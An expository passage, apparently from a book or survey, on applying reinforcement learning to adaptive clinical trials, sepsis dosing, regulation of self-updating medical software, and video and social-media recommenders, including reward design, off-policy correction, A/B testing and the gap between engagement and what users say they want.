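Research ethicists call this uncertainty *equipoise* and usually require it before a trial may assign treatments at random. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that equipoise depends on disagreement in the expert community, not on the opinion of an individual doctor. By the same reasoning, a program that uses Thompson sampling can preserve equipoise even though its estimates soon favor one treatment. After the first 20 messages in the example above, the program calculates that one message is 80 percent likely to be better, yet it still sends the other to some people. Equipoise remains because six successes against four would not persuade many experts. At some point the evidence would persuade them, so a trial needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when to stop.

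Shifting patients towards the treatment that looks better can leave a trial unable to show which treatment is better, even though it seems kinder than assigning them by a fixed coin flip. In 1985, Robert Bartlett and colleagues reported a trial of a machine that does the work of newborns' lungs. The chance of receiving the machine rose with each success. Eleven babies received it and survived, while the only baby to receive conventional treatment died. Many doctors were unwilling to draw conclusions from one baby. In a British trial reported in 1996, 54 of the 92 babies assigned to conventional care died, compared with 30 of the 93 assigned to the machine. A more balanced first trial would have put more babies at risk at the time, but it might have settled the question sooner.

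The benefits of exploration also go largely to other people. Oralytics recruited about five participants every two weeks, so the first participants had finished before more than half of the others joined. These early participants received prompts from a program that had little data, and later participants benefited from the data they provided. That is easy to accept when the burden is a few pointless messages, but when it is serious, patients need to know that the program is experimenting and that others may gain more than they do.

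Informed consent is harder to give when the treatment rule will change in ways that nobody can predict. Limits on the probabilities also help here, because a researcher can tell participants that the chance of a suggestion will always be between 10 and 80 percent. Patients with sepsis may be too ill to consent. The plan for XP2 includes patients unless they have opted out of the use of their data, while doctors can decline to take part. That may be reasonable for a study of whether software works in a ward. A program that randomised the doses of very sick patients would need a stronger justification, and should at least choose only among doses that doctors already consider acceptable.

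### Whether a doctor's veto protects patients

All the hospital systems described here leave the final decision to a doctor. How much this protects patients depends on whether doctors reject bad advice more often than good advice, and acceptance rates don't measure that. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors followed 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9 percent). They may have checked every dose and found nearly all sensible, or they may have stopped checking. Wang and colleagues found that specialists adopted more of RL-DITR's recommendations when they reviewed them again at least two weeks later, and interpret this as growing trust, but over-reliance would produce the same pattern.

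A better test is to deliberately give doctors wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 percent to below 50 percent.

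Researchers have set up similar experiments for treatment. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed doctors in a mock intensive care ward with a mannequin, an experimenter playing a nurse, and a screen showing AI recommendations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an experiment in which doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressors for six simulated sepsis patients and received safe or unsafe advice. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93 percent of the time. A registry entry on Syfrah describes a study of insulin dosing in which four senior and four junior doctors receive faulty advice with an explanation, to see how it affects their doses and confidence.

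Such experiments mostly test errors that a competent doctor could recognise, but learned policies may also make errors that look reasonable. If a policy recommended slightly too much vasopressor for every patient, each dose could fall within the range that doctors use, and no single dose would prompt a doctor to veto it. In sepsis, doctors turn to a learned policy because they disagree about the right dose, so they have no agreed standard to check it against. A doctor's veto therefore protects patients well against a tenfold overdose but poorly against a small, consistent bias, which only a comparison of patients' outcomes can reveal.

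Vetoes also mean that a trial measures the joint decisions of the doctor and the program, rather than the program's alone. Researchers should record both the recommended and the actual dose. This is essential if the program is still learning, because it would otherwise attribute the results of the doctor's dose to its own recommendation.

### Rules for software that keeps learning

Trials need ethical approval. A treatment policy sold as a product usually also falls under the rules for medical devices, which regulators wrote mainly for devices that stay the same after approval. A program that updates itself weekly might in principle need new approval every week.

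The US Congress addressed this in December 2022 by allowing manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes may be automatic and may differ between hospitals, but the device must keep its intended use. For a learner like Oralytics, the plan could specify the weekly update, the limits on the probabilities, and the results that would trigger a fallback.

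Some software for doctors falls outside the FDA's device rules. One condition for this exclusion is that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. A neural network policy that outputs a dose without explaining why would have difficulty meeting this condition.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software that informs treatment decisions by how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software whose errors could cause death belongs to the highest risk class, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need such an assessment. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must also guard against feedback loops,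 in which biased outputs distort the data the system later learns from. Like the American rules, the Act allows for planned changes. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

The Medical Device Regulation already applies, while the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check the amended text for the binding date.

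## Learning recommendations from user behaviour

A video site can try a new policy on a small share of its users and measure the results within a week, which few hospitals could do with a new treatment policy. The site's main difficulty is scale, since the catalogue may hold millions of videos and each user sees a tiny part of it. Most of the records also come from earlier versions of the recommender.

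### State, action and reward in a feed

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) models a feed that plays one music track at a time. The state is the tracks the user has heard and how they responded to them. The action is the next track. The reward is 1 for a like plus 0.1 times the fraction of the track the user played, so one like counts as much as ten complete plays.

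After each track, the system adds the track and the response to the history, which gives the next state. Tracks that users search for also enter the history, but they don't count as actions because the recommender didn't choose them. A trajectory is an unbroken run of recommended tracks, and the discount factor is 0.9 per track.

### Three ways to choose the next clip

Suppose a viewer has just finished a cooking video and the site can show one of three clips. The site receives a reward of 1 for each click, and the viewer leaves if a clip doesn't appeal to them.

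| Clip | Chance of a click | Later clicks, if the viewer clicks | Expected clicks from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen mishaps | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 |
| First lesson in a bread course | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 |
| New clip on knife skills | 4 clicks in 10 showings | Unknown | Unknown |

A system that only predicts clicks shows the mishaps. A contextual bandit, which treats each decision separately but explores, usually does the same, but it sometimes tries the new clip because, after only ten showings, the clip's true click rate could still be above 0.5. If every click rate was equally plausible beforehand, Thompson sampling would show the new clip about 27 percent of the time. A reinforcement learner that has learned the later effects shows the bread lesson, although fewer people click on it.

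*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) explains that bandits treat every visit as if it came from a new user. In one example, a car maker's website could offer a discount at once, or first mention attractive financing and a good service department. Suppose 100 people see the discount on their only visit and 20 click. With the slower approach, the same 100 people make four visits each and click 40 times in total. Clicks per visit fall from 0.2 to 0.1, but clicks per visitor rise from 0.2 to 0.4. A company that measured only clicks per visit would choose the worse policy.

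### Google's REINFORCE recommender

Later recommenders still build on two systems that Google tested on YouTube in the late 2010s. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, described the earlier one. A neural network summarises the user's history and gives each of millions of videos a probability. REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, then changes the network's parameters in proportion to

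R × gradient of log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the policy's probability of recommending video a in state s, and R is the return that followed. The gradient points in the direction that makes the video more likely, so videos followed by higher returns get a larger push. The return covered only the next 4 to 10 hours, so "long-term" here meant the same day.

REINFORCE assumes that the current policy chose the videos in the data, but at YouTube most of the data came from older systems. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old system shows the worst item most often and the best one least often, and earns 4 points on average. A learner that ignores how the old system chose items ends up choosing each one in proportion to its reward times how often the old system showed it, so it favours the middle items and averages 5.5 points, no better than choosing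 at random. Correcting for how often the old system showed each item lets the learner learn to pick the best one every time.

The correction multiplies each update by the importance weight for that recommendation, π(a | s) / β(a | s), where β is the old system's policy. The researchers had to estimate β with a second output of the network, because several recommenders had produced the logs and they didn't control all of them. A full correction would also include the weights for later recommendations. The researchers used only the current recommendation's weight, which introduces some bias but makes the updates much less noisy.

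Even a single ratio can be very large if the old system rarely chose a video, so the researchers capped weights at about 20. In a live test, raising the cap to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52 percent, probably because the policy learned too much from a few rare recommendations that happened to do well.

The last adjustment deals with showing several videos at once. A policy trained to find the single best video puts nearly all its probability on that video and loses track of the second best. Chen and colleagues therefore treated the system as drawing K videos independently, so a video with probability π appears in the list with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. Training on this probability multiplies the update by

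K × (1 − π)^(K − 1)

With K = 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for a very unlikely video, 3.3 at π = 0.1 and only 0.08 at π = 0.3. At π = 0.3, the video already has a 99.7 percent chance of appearing in the list, so raising its probability further would achieve little, and other good videos can gain probability instead. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video in the list and that the return from that video doesn't depend on the others.

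In live tests, learning from slightly randomised recommendations raised watch time by 0.07 percent. The correction for old logs didn't significantly change watch time, but users viewed 0.53 percent more videos. The adjustment for lists then raised watch time by 0.85 percent. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, these gains can't be added together, because each improvement became part of the baseline for testing the next one.

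### How SlateQ values a list

Q-learning could in principle treat every possible list as one action, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten videos from 1,000. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, avoided this with a method called SlateQ, which calculates the value of a list from the values of its items:

value of list = sum over items i of P(user picks i from the list) × Q(s, i)

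Q(s, i) is the expected return once the user has picked item i. The formula is exact if the user picks at most one item from each list and the reward and next state depend only on that item. The second condition can fail, for example if a thumbnail the viewer ignores makes them curious later.

Suppose further showings of the knife-skills clip confirm its click rate of 0.4, and a click on it leads to one later click on average. The site now shows two clips together. The viewer either picks one of them or leaves, with the probability of each option proportional to its appeal. The appeal is 3 for the mishaps clip, 2 for each of the other clips and 3 for leaving, which matches the click rates in the earlier table.

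- Mishaps and bread: 3/8 × 1.4 + 2/8 × 2.5 = 1.15 expected clicks
- Bread and knife skills: 2/7 × 2.5 + 2/7 × 2 = 1.29 expected clicks

The viewer is more likely to click on something in the first list (63 percent versus 57 percent), but the second list is worth more over the session. The system can calculate any list's value over the session after learning only one value per clip and how viewers choose.

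In a simulation with 20 items and lists of three, a learner that kept a separate value for each of the 1,140 possible lists beat random recommendations by 2.2 percent. A version of SlateQ beat random recommendations by 6.3 percent and needed about a sixth of the training time. In a three-week live test on YouTube's homepage, SlateQ significantly increased the time users spent per session, compared with a production system that optimised immediate engagement.

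### Learning from whole sessions

In a July 2026 study, Matveev and colleagues restored some of the later ratios that the YouTube system had dropped. Their importance weight multiplies the ratios for up to ten consecutive tracks. They trained on Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions, and kept the last week for testing.

They compared REINFORCE with two supervised methods. One predicts the track the old system recommended next, and the other learns only from tracks users liked or played to the end. All three had the same architecture, starting point, data and computing budget. The table shows their estimated returns per session. The old system's recorded return was 0.5855.

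| Method | Importance sampling | Learned model of users | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next track | 1.3065 | 0.5279 | 0.6046 |
| Liked or finished tracks | 1.3317 | 0.5384 | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE | 1.4677 | 0.5395 | 0.6306 |

REINFORCE ranks first under all three estimators, but they give conflicting results on whether it beats the old system. Its estimated return is two and a half times the recorded return under importance sampling, but below the recorded return under the model of users. The researchers attribute the first result partly to clipped weights and imperfect estimates of the old system's probabilities. Under the doubly robust estimator, REINFORCE beats the better supervised method by 2 percent, and about half of that gain comes from using ten ratios instead of one. The study gives no uncertainty intervals for these differences.

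The best cap on the weights was 0.5, far below YouTube's. With this cap, every sequence that the new policy is at least half as likely to produce as the old policy gets the same weight. The correction therefore mostly reduces the influence of choices that the new policy is much less likely to make.

The study includes no live test. The researchers plan to check whether their offline measures predict live results on a short-video platform.

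### Recommenders that generate items

Most large recommenders work in stages, with one model retrieving candidates and another ranking them. A generative recommender can replace several of these stages with a single model. Each item gets a short code, and the model generates the code of the next item much as a language model generates words. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company whose two main feeds reach 400 million people a day, built a generative recommender called OneRec.

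*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train OneRec, a model that recommends videos by generating codes that identify them. For each user, the model proposes many videos, a separate *reward model* scores them by predicting how the user would respond, and training makes the higher-scoring videos more likely to be proposed. Unexpectedly, more than half of the codes the model generated after this training matched no real video. An extra reward for valid codes raised the share that matched real videos to 95 percent.

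In a one-week test on 5 percent of traffic, the trained model only matched Kuaishou's existing system. Time spent rose by 0.01 percent in the main app and 0.06 percent in a lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. When the reward model also selected among the generated videos, the gains rose to 0.54 and 1.24 percent, so much of the system's advantage came from filtering the output.

Its successor learns from real user responses. According to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), it counts a video as a success if the user watched it for an unusually long time compared with other videos of similar length, and as a failure if the user pressed "dislike". All other videos are ignored in training.

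Failures can make training unstable. When a standard method reduces a video's probability, π, the size of the update is proportional to 1/π, so it is largest for videos the model already considers unlikely. OneRec-V2 limits this factor to 1/(1 − π), which lowers it from 100 to about 1 when π = 0.01. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, tested this method on public datasets and found that it trained more stably than its rivals, with competitive accuracy.

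Pinterest's RecoMind is closer to full reinforcement learning because it plans over a whole session. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) turned an existing model that predicts users' responses into a simulator, trained RecoMind in it with a form of Q-learning, and tested the result on 40 million users.

Several shopping sites have also tested generative recommenders. *GenRec* (2026) describes one that the Chinese retailer JD has fully deployed. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a method that limits the influence of unreliable reward scores. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a related technique, in which a model learns from other models' judgements of its own output, and reports a test on the wholesale site 1688 in September and October 2026.

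| System | Compared with | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| RecoMind | Ranking by predicted saves | Videos watched for at least 10 seconds +15.8%, saves +3.7% |
| OneRec-V2 | First OneRec system | Time in app +0.47% (main app), +0.74% (Lite) |
| GenRec | Earlier recommender | Clicks +9.5%, purchases +8.7% (without reinforcement learning, +8.5% and +7.3%) |
| Adaptive loss balancing | System in use at the time | Time on page +0.23% |
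| Diverse-teacher distillation | Same kind of model without the extra training | Sales +3.4% (interval 0.8 to 6.1) |

The comparisons differ too much to rank the systems. RecoMind's large gain was measured against a system that ranked videos only by how likely users were to save them, and the gain might have been smaller against a ranker that also predicted watching. OneRec-V2 also changed the model's architecture, so reinforcement learning explains only part of its gain. At JD, reinforcement learning added about one percentage point to a gain that came mostly from the generative model.

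These results also provide little evidence about whether recommenders plan ahead. Matveev and colleagues argue that systems such as OneRec learn to agree with a reward model rather than to maximise long-term reward. The OneRec-V2 team acknowledges that its system relies on rules linking short-term watching to long-term value and doesn't optimise that value directly. A recommender can therefore use reinforcement learning and still choose each item much as a bandit algorithm would.

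### What A/B tests detect and miss

All these live results come from A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new system and compares the groups. Randomisation prevents the confounding that affects hospital records, and large groups make small differences detectable. Suppose people watch for an hour a day on average, with a standard deviation of an hour. With 10,000 users in each group, the standard error of the difference is 51 seconds, or 1.4 percent. With 12 million, it is 1.5 seconds, or 0.04 percent. Kuaishou regards a change of 0.1 percent in time spent in the app as statistically significant.

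Short tests can miss slow effects. Suppose a new policy makes each user watch 1 percent more but drives away an extra 0.5 percent of users every month. The policy would look better in a one-week test, with total watching up by 0.9 percent. After two months the gain would be gone, and after six months total watching would be down by 2 percent.

Longer tests help. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. The new system increased clicks by users returning to content, and the increase was larger for returns within seven days than for same-day returns.

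Companies also look for early signs of effects that take a long time to appear. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), also from Pinterest, measures "successful sessions", which correlate with how many users are active each week. But enthusiastic users may have more successful sessions and also return more often, so a policy that increases successful sessions won't necessarily keep people coming back.

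An A/B test also assumes that one user's recommendations don't affect another's experience. Theocharous and colleagues give the example of a theme park app. If it sends 1 percent of visitors on a quiet route, they avoid the queues, but the route would get crowded if the app sent everyone there. How a company divides its users can also blur the comparison. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a test at Kwai Brazil that randomised devices instead of people, so someone with two phones could have used both versions.

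Systems that keep learning create another link between the groups. In most of the YouTube tests, nearly all the training data for the new policy came from users of the old one. Kuaishou could measure this effect because OneRec already handled a quarter of its traffic. On the main app, a version trained only on the older system's recommendations reduced comments by 5 percent, while a version that also learned from OneRec's own recommendations increased them by 6.4 percent. A small test of the first version would have been misleading about how the method performs at full scale.

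Some harms go unnoticed because nobody measures them, or because the main test is too limited to reveal them. In the main test of OneRec-V2, the new model handled only some of the test group's requests. Kuaishou also ran a smaller test in which the model handled all of them. Users in that test spent more time in the app, but views of new videos fell by 44.7 percent on the main app and 36.7 percent on Kuaishou Lite. If new creators gave up as a result, both groups would eventually have fewer videos to choose from, and comparing the groups would not reveal the loss. In the first OneRec system, Kuaishou noticed an increase in recycled clips from content farms. It lowered the reward for these clips, which cut their exposure by 9.6 percent without affecting watch time.

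### Why simulated users are weak evidence

Researchers without their own platform often test recommenders on simulated users. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) combined a language model that chooses categories with a reinforcement learner that chooses items within them. Because live tests can be too expensive, they tested the system in KuaiSim, which uses logged data to simulate users' responses and their decisions to leave.

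One of their two datasets covers 27,077 users and 7,551 items but has records for only 0.7 percent of the possible user-item pairs. For the rest, the simulator has to infer a response from other users and items. The existing records also reflect what an earlier recommender showed. A policy that makes unusual recommendations therefore depends most on inferred responses, and a policy trained in the simulator may learn recommendations that work only because an inferred response is wrong.

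Using the same model to choose recommendations and to score them makes this worse. Matveev and colleagues used their model of users to simulate several possible futures and picked the recommendation that led to the best one. The estimated return rose with the number of simulated futures, but the researchers acknowledge that this is not independent evidence of a better policy, because the same model produced the estimate.

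RecoMind is one of the few cases where readers can compare simulated and live results.

| Measure | Simulated change | Live change |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.9% |
| Watched for at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.8% |
| Saved | +4.8% | +3.7% |
| Hidden | −2.5% | Not reported |

The simulator predicted the direction of all three changes in the live results, but it underestimated the increase in videos watched by a factor of three. Ben Ayed and colleagues had built it from 700 million recent sessions on the same platform, far more data than most academic simulators have. It still simplified how people behave, because it added a response to a user's history only if the predicted probability passed a threshold such as 0.5. A simulated user with a steady 10 percent chance of saving each video would therefore never have a save on record.

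## Rewards that stand in for what people want

A learned policy maximises the reward its designer chose, even when that reward is a poor match for what people want, and more data doesn't correct the mismatch. This causes little trouble in poker cash games, where every chip is worth a fixed amount of money and the result is known at the end of the hand. Luck affects each result but evens out over many hands. Chips are a worse measure in tournaments, where prizes depend on the order in which players go out, and for people who play mainly for fun.

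Survival is the main goal in treating sepsis, but the learner observes the outcome only once per patient, often after a dozen or more decisions. The outcome also depends on how sick the patient was, so a patient may survive poor treatment or die despite good care. A reward based only on survival also gives the same score to someone who goes home well and someone who leaves dependent on a ventilator. Designers therefore often add signals that arrive sooner, such as blood pressure, lactate or the SOFA score for organ failure.

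Clicks and watch time arrive at once and in huge numbers, but they only hint at whether a user was glad to have watched.

### How an extra signal can change the best treatment

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes a sepsis system that receives a reward of 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies. It also receives smaller rewards at each step, including

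−2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The function tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1, which is meant to stop the intermediate rewards from outweighing survival.

Suppose a slow treatment saves 80 percent of patients and leaves lactate unchanged. A fast one saves 78 percent and lowers lactate by 1 millimole per litre in a single step. The two are otherwise alike.

| | Slow treatment | Fast treatment |
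|---|---|---|
| Average reward for survival | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Reward for lower lactate | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 9.0 | 9.9 |

The fast treatment now ranks first, even though two more patients in every hundred die with it. Under these weights, one such fall in lactate counts as much as saving five more patients in every hundred.

The formula also has a loophole, because tanh shrinks large changes more than small ones. If lactate falls by 1 in each of three steps and then rises by 3 in one step, it is back where it started, but the system has gained about 2.6 points. A cap on the total reward limits this gain but doesn't remove it.

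In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that designers can add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives each state a score Φ and adds the change in score, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the reward. Suppose the score is −2 for each unit of lactate and 0 once the stay ends, with no discounting. For a patient who starts with a lactate of 4, the fast treatment earns 2 when lactate falls to 3 and 6 at the end, while the slow treatment earns nothing at first and 8 at the end. Both treatments earn 8 in total, so the choice between them again depends on survival.

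### Comparing rewards for sepsis

Shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, which helps only if that reward already describes good care. In *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward based on survival alone doesn't. They had a language model write rewards that favour normal measurements, give less weight to old measurements and penalise large doses, but don't include survival itself. They compared these rewards with three standard designs, using records of 7,501 sepsis patients.

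| Reward used in training | Estimated value of the policy | Agreement with doctors on patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | −45.3 | 25.4% |
| SOFA score only | −13.1 | 27.5% |
| Survival plus intermediate signals | −17.7 | 27.5% |
| medR, best version | −12.4 | 27.7% |

To compare the policies on one scale, Xu and colleagues scored them all with a further reward written by another language model. The estimated values therefore measure how well each policy does on that reward, not how many lives it would save. The value for the best version of medR barely differs from that for the plain SOFA reward, and their intervals overlap.

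Xu and colleagues also warn that a policy can collect rewards for stability by keeping patients stable without helping them recover. Their formula rewards changes in a health score, which it scales down over time to encourage early recovery. But when the changes are added up over a stay, the intermediate scores cancel out, as in the shaping example, leaving only the first and last scores and the dose penalties. An early recovery therefore earns more only if the record also ends sooner. The scaling also makes the last score smaller relative to the dose penalty, which may partly explain why medR's policies gave smaller doses than the others.

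Clinical notes contain judgements that survival and laboratory values don't capture. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score discharge summaries from 1 (a sudden, possibly avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). A patient who survived but became dependent on dialysis would usually score 3. On a sample of 150 summaries, the model's scores matched those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians' scores matched one another.

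The researchers then trained a neural network to assign a reward to each treatment decision, so that a higher-scoring stay would have a larger total reward than a lower-scoring one. The full dataset had 25,370 stays. Compared with a reward based only on survival, the learned reward correlated more strongly with days free of organ support in the first week (0.48 against 0.38), but slightly less strongly with death (−0.57 against −0.64).

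Patients also tended to do better when their doses were close to those recommended by the policy trained on this reward. Each standard deviation further from the recommended doses was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support, a stronger association than for policies trained on the other rewards. The association with death was about the same for all the policies except one trained on vital signs. The associations were weaker in 4,404 Amsterdam patients, but the policies ranked in the same order.

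This evidence has the same weakness as the graphs that Gottesman and colleagues reproduced with a policy of never treating. Tan and colleagues tested a random policy, which showed only weak associations, but they didn't test a policy of never treating. Discharge summaries also cover the whole hospital stay, so the learned reward may credit early doses with the effects of later care.

### Do choices reveal what users want?

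Economists use the term *revealed preference* for the idea that people's choices show what they want. In recommendation, the argument is that users know their own tastes and could spend their time on something else, so if they keep watching, the videos are probably worth more to them than the alternatives. A platform can also observe nearly every user's behaviour, whereas few people answer surveys, and those who do lose nothing by answering carelessly.

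Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that people often choose things they don't want. A party guest may finish a bowl of crisps while hoping the host won't refill it, but a host who looks only at the empty bowl will bring more.

In their model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side until it loses interest, and costs W, the value of the user's time elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side remains interested with probability q. The impulsive side continues to the next item with probability p, whether or not the reflective side is still interested. For someone who visits the site, the averages are

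items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. The site starts with q = 0.8 and p = 0, then tries several changes.

| Version of the site | Items watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 2.5 |
| More lasting interest (q = 5/6) | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop (p = 1/2) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Even harder to stop (p = 2/3) | 7 | 0.5 |
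| Harder still (p = 3/4) | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test of session length can't distinguish the second row from the third, although one change helps users and the other hurts them. In the last row, a visit would have a negative value, so the user stays away. Engagement would rise steadily and then collapse. This can happen even if the company cares only about its users' welfare, because it misinterprets their behaviour.

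In the model, content that people find hard to stop watching isn't necessarily bad, since it may also be more valuable to them. Users are also assumed to predict correctly what a visit is worth, so nobody visits expecting to end up worse off. People who misjudge this could do worse than the model suggests.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how far engagement and stated preferences differ. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users through an online paid-task platform. For each user they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see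 more like it.

The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
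| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Users therefore said they slightly preferred the engagement-based tweets overall, and the ranking did worse by this measure only for political tweets. The evidence for such rankings is clearer in users' behaviour. In a seven-week experiment in 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found that switching users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement.

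Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by picking the ten tweets each user rated highest from the roughly twenty collected. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement-based feed, mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A version that favoured the less hostile of equally rated tweets greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side.

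About half of the tweets available to the simulated feed came from the engagement ranking, so a site choosing from millions of posts might find better ones. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and the study measured immediate reactions rather than lasting effects.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with users' personal values instead of their ratings of individual posts. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers surveyed 715 users and found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the users' values.

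### Surveys and predicted satisfaction

The most direct remedy is to ask users, but few of them answer. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5 percent of views, and that people respond less than 2 percent of the time. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Companies therefore train models to predict the answers that other users would give.

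Kuaishou's system learns from survey answers in a separate part of the network, so that the far more plentiful behavioural data don't outweigh them. It then nudges the main ranking towards videos that people said they were satisfied with. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar approach based on how well a video matches the user's interests. When Meta's earlier rules classified a video as a good match, users agreed 48.3 percent of the time. The survey-trained model raised this to 63.2 percent.

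| Change in live tests | Meta | Kuaishou, two settings |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable answers | +5.4% | +0.9%, +0.5% |
| Unfavourable answers | −6.8% | −0.7%, −1.1% |
| Engagement | +5.2% overall | Watch time +0.6%, +0.5% |

Neither company had to give up engagement to improve its survey results. But a company is less likely to adopt or publish a system that makes users happier but reduces watch time, so these examples may be unrepresentative. Even *MTRec* (2025), which infers hidden satisfaction from behaviour, measured success in its live test by viewing time, which rose by about 7 percent.

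The effect on engagement can also change over time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that when YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. At Facebook, removing several quality measures from the ranking raised activity slightly after a month but lowered it after two years. Abandoning engagement ranking reduces use much more. Near-chronological feeds cut time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months.

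Survey answers are also biased, partly because of who gets the question. Kuaishou asks only after a user has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses many videos that people dislike immediately. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, avoided this by also surveying people about videos they had skipped. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of users who seldom respond, but this can't correct for differences they didn't record.

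The wording of survey questions also matters. Cunningham and colleagues report that most answers on five-point scales are a 4 or a 5, and that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. Bakhshi and colleagues compared that question with two others, collecting between 58,872 and 76,263 answers to each across 18 countries. The best predictor of whether users came back the next day was their answer when asked how likely they were to return for similar posts.

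The model by Kleinberg and colleagues gives some support for this choice. In it, the reflective side decides whether to visit, so returning is better evidence of value than staying. But the question asks users what they expect to do rather than what they want to do, and a smoker who wishes to quit can still accurately predict smoking tomorrow.

Recommendations that get better answers about individual videos may also do little to improve people's lives. Cunningham and colleagues found that even large ranking changes typically move measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

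### User controls and limits

Controls let users correct the ranking, but on most platforms only a few percent use them. Default settings matter far more. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default.

Rare feedback can be useful if a model generalises from it. Facebook used clicks on a button that dismissed posts to predict what other users would dislike. Adding these predictions to the ranking improved "worth your time" answers by 3.3 percent and reduced inflammatory viral content by 8 to 10 percent.

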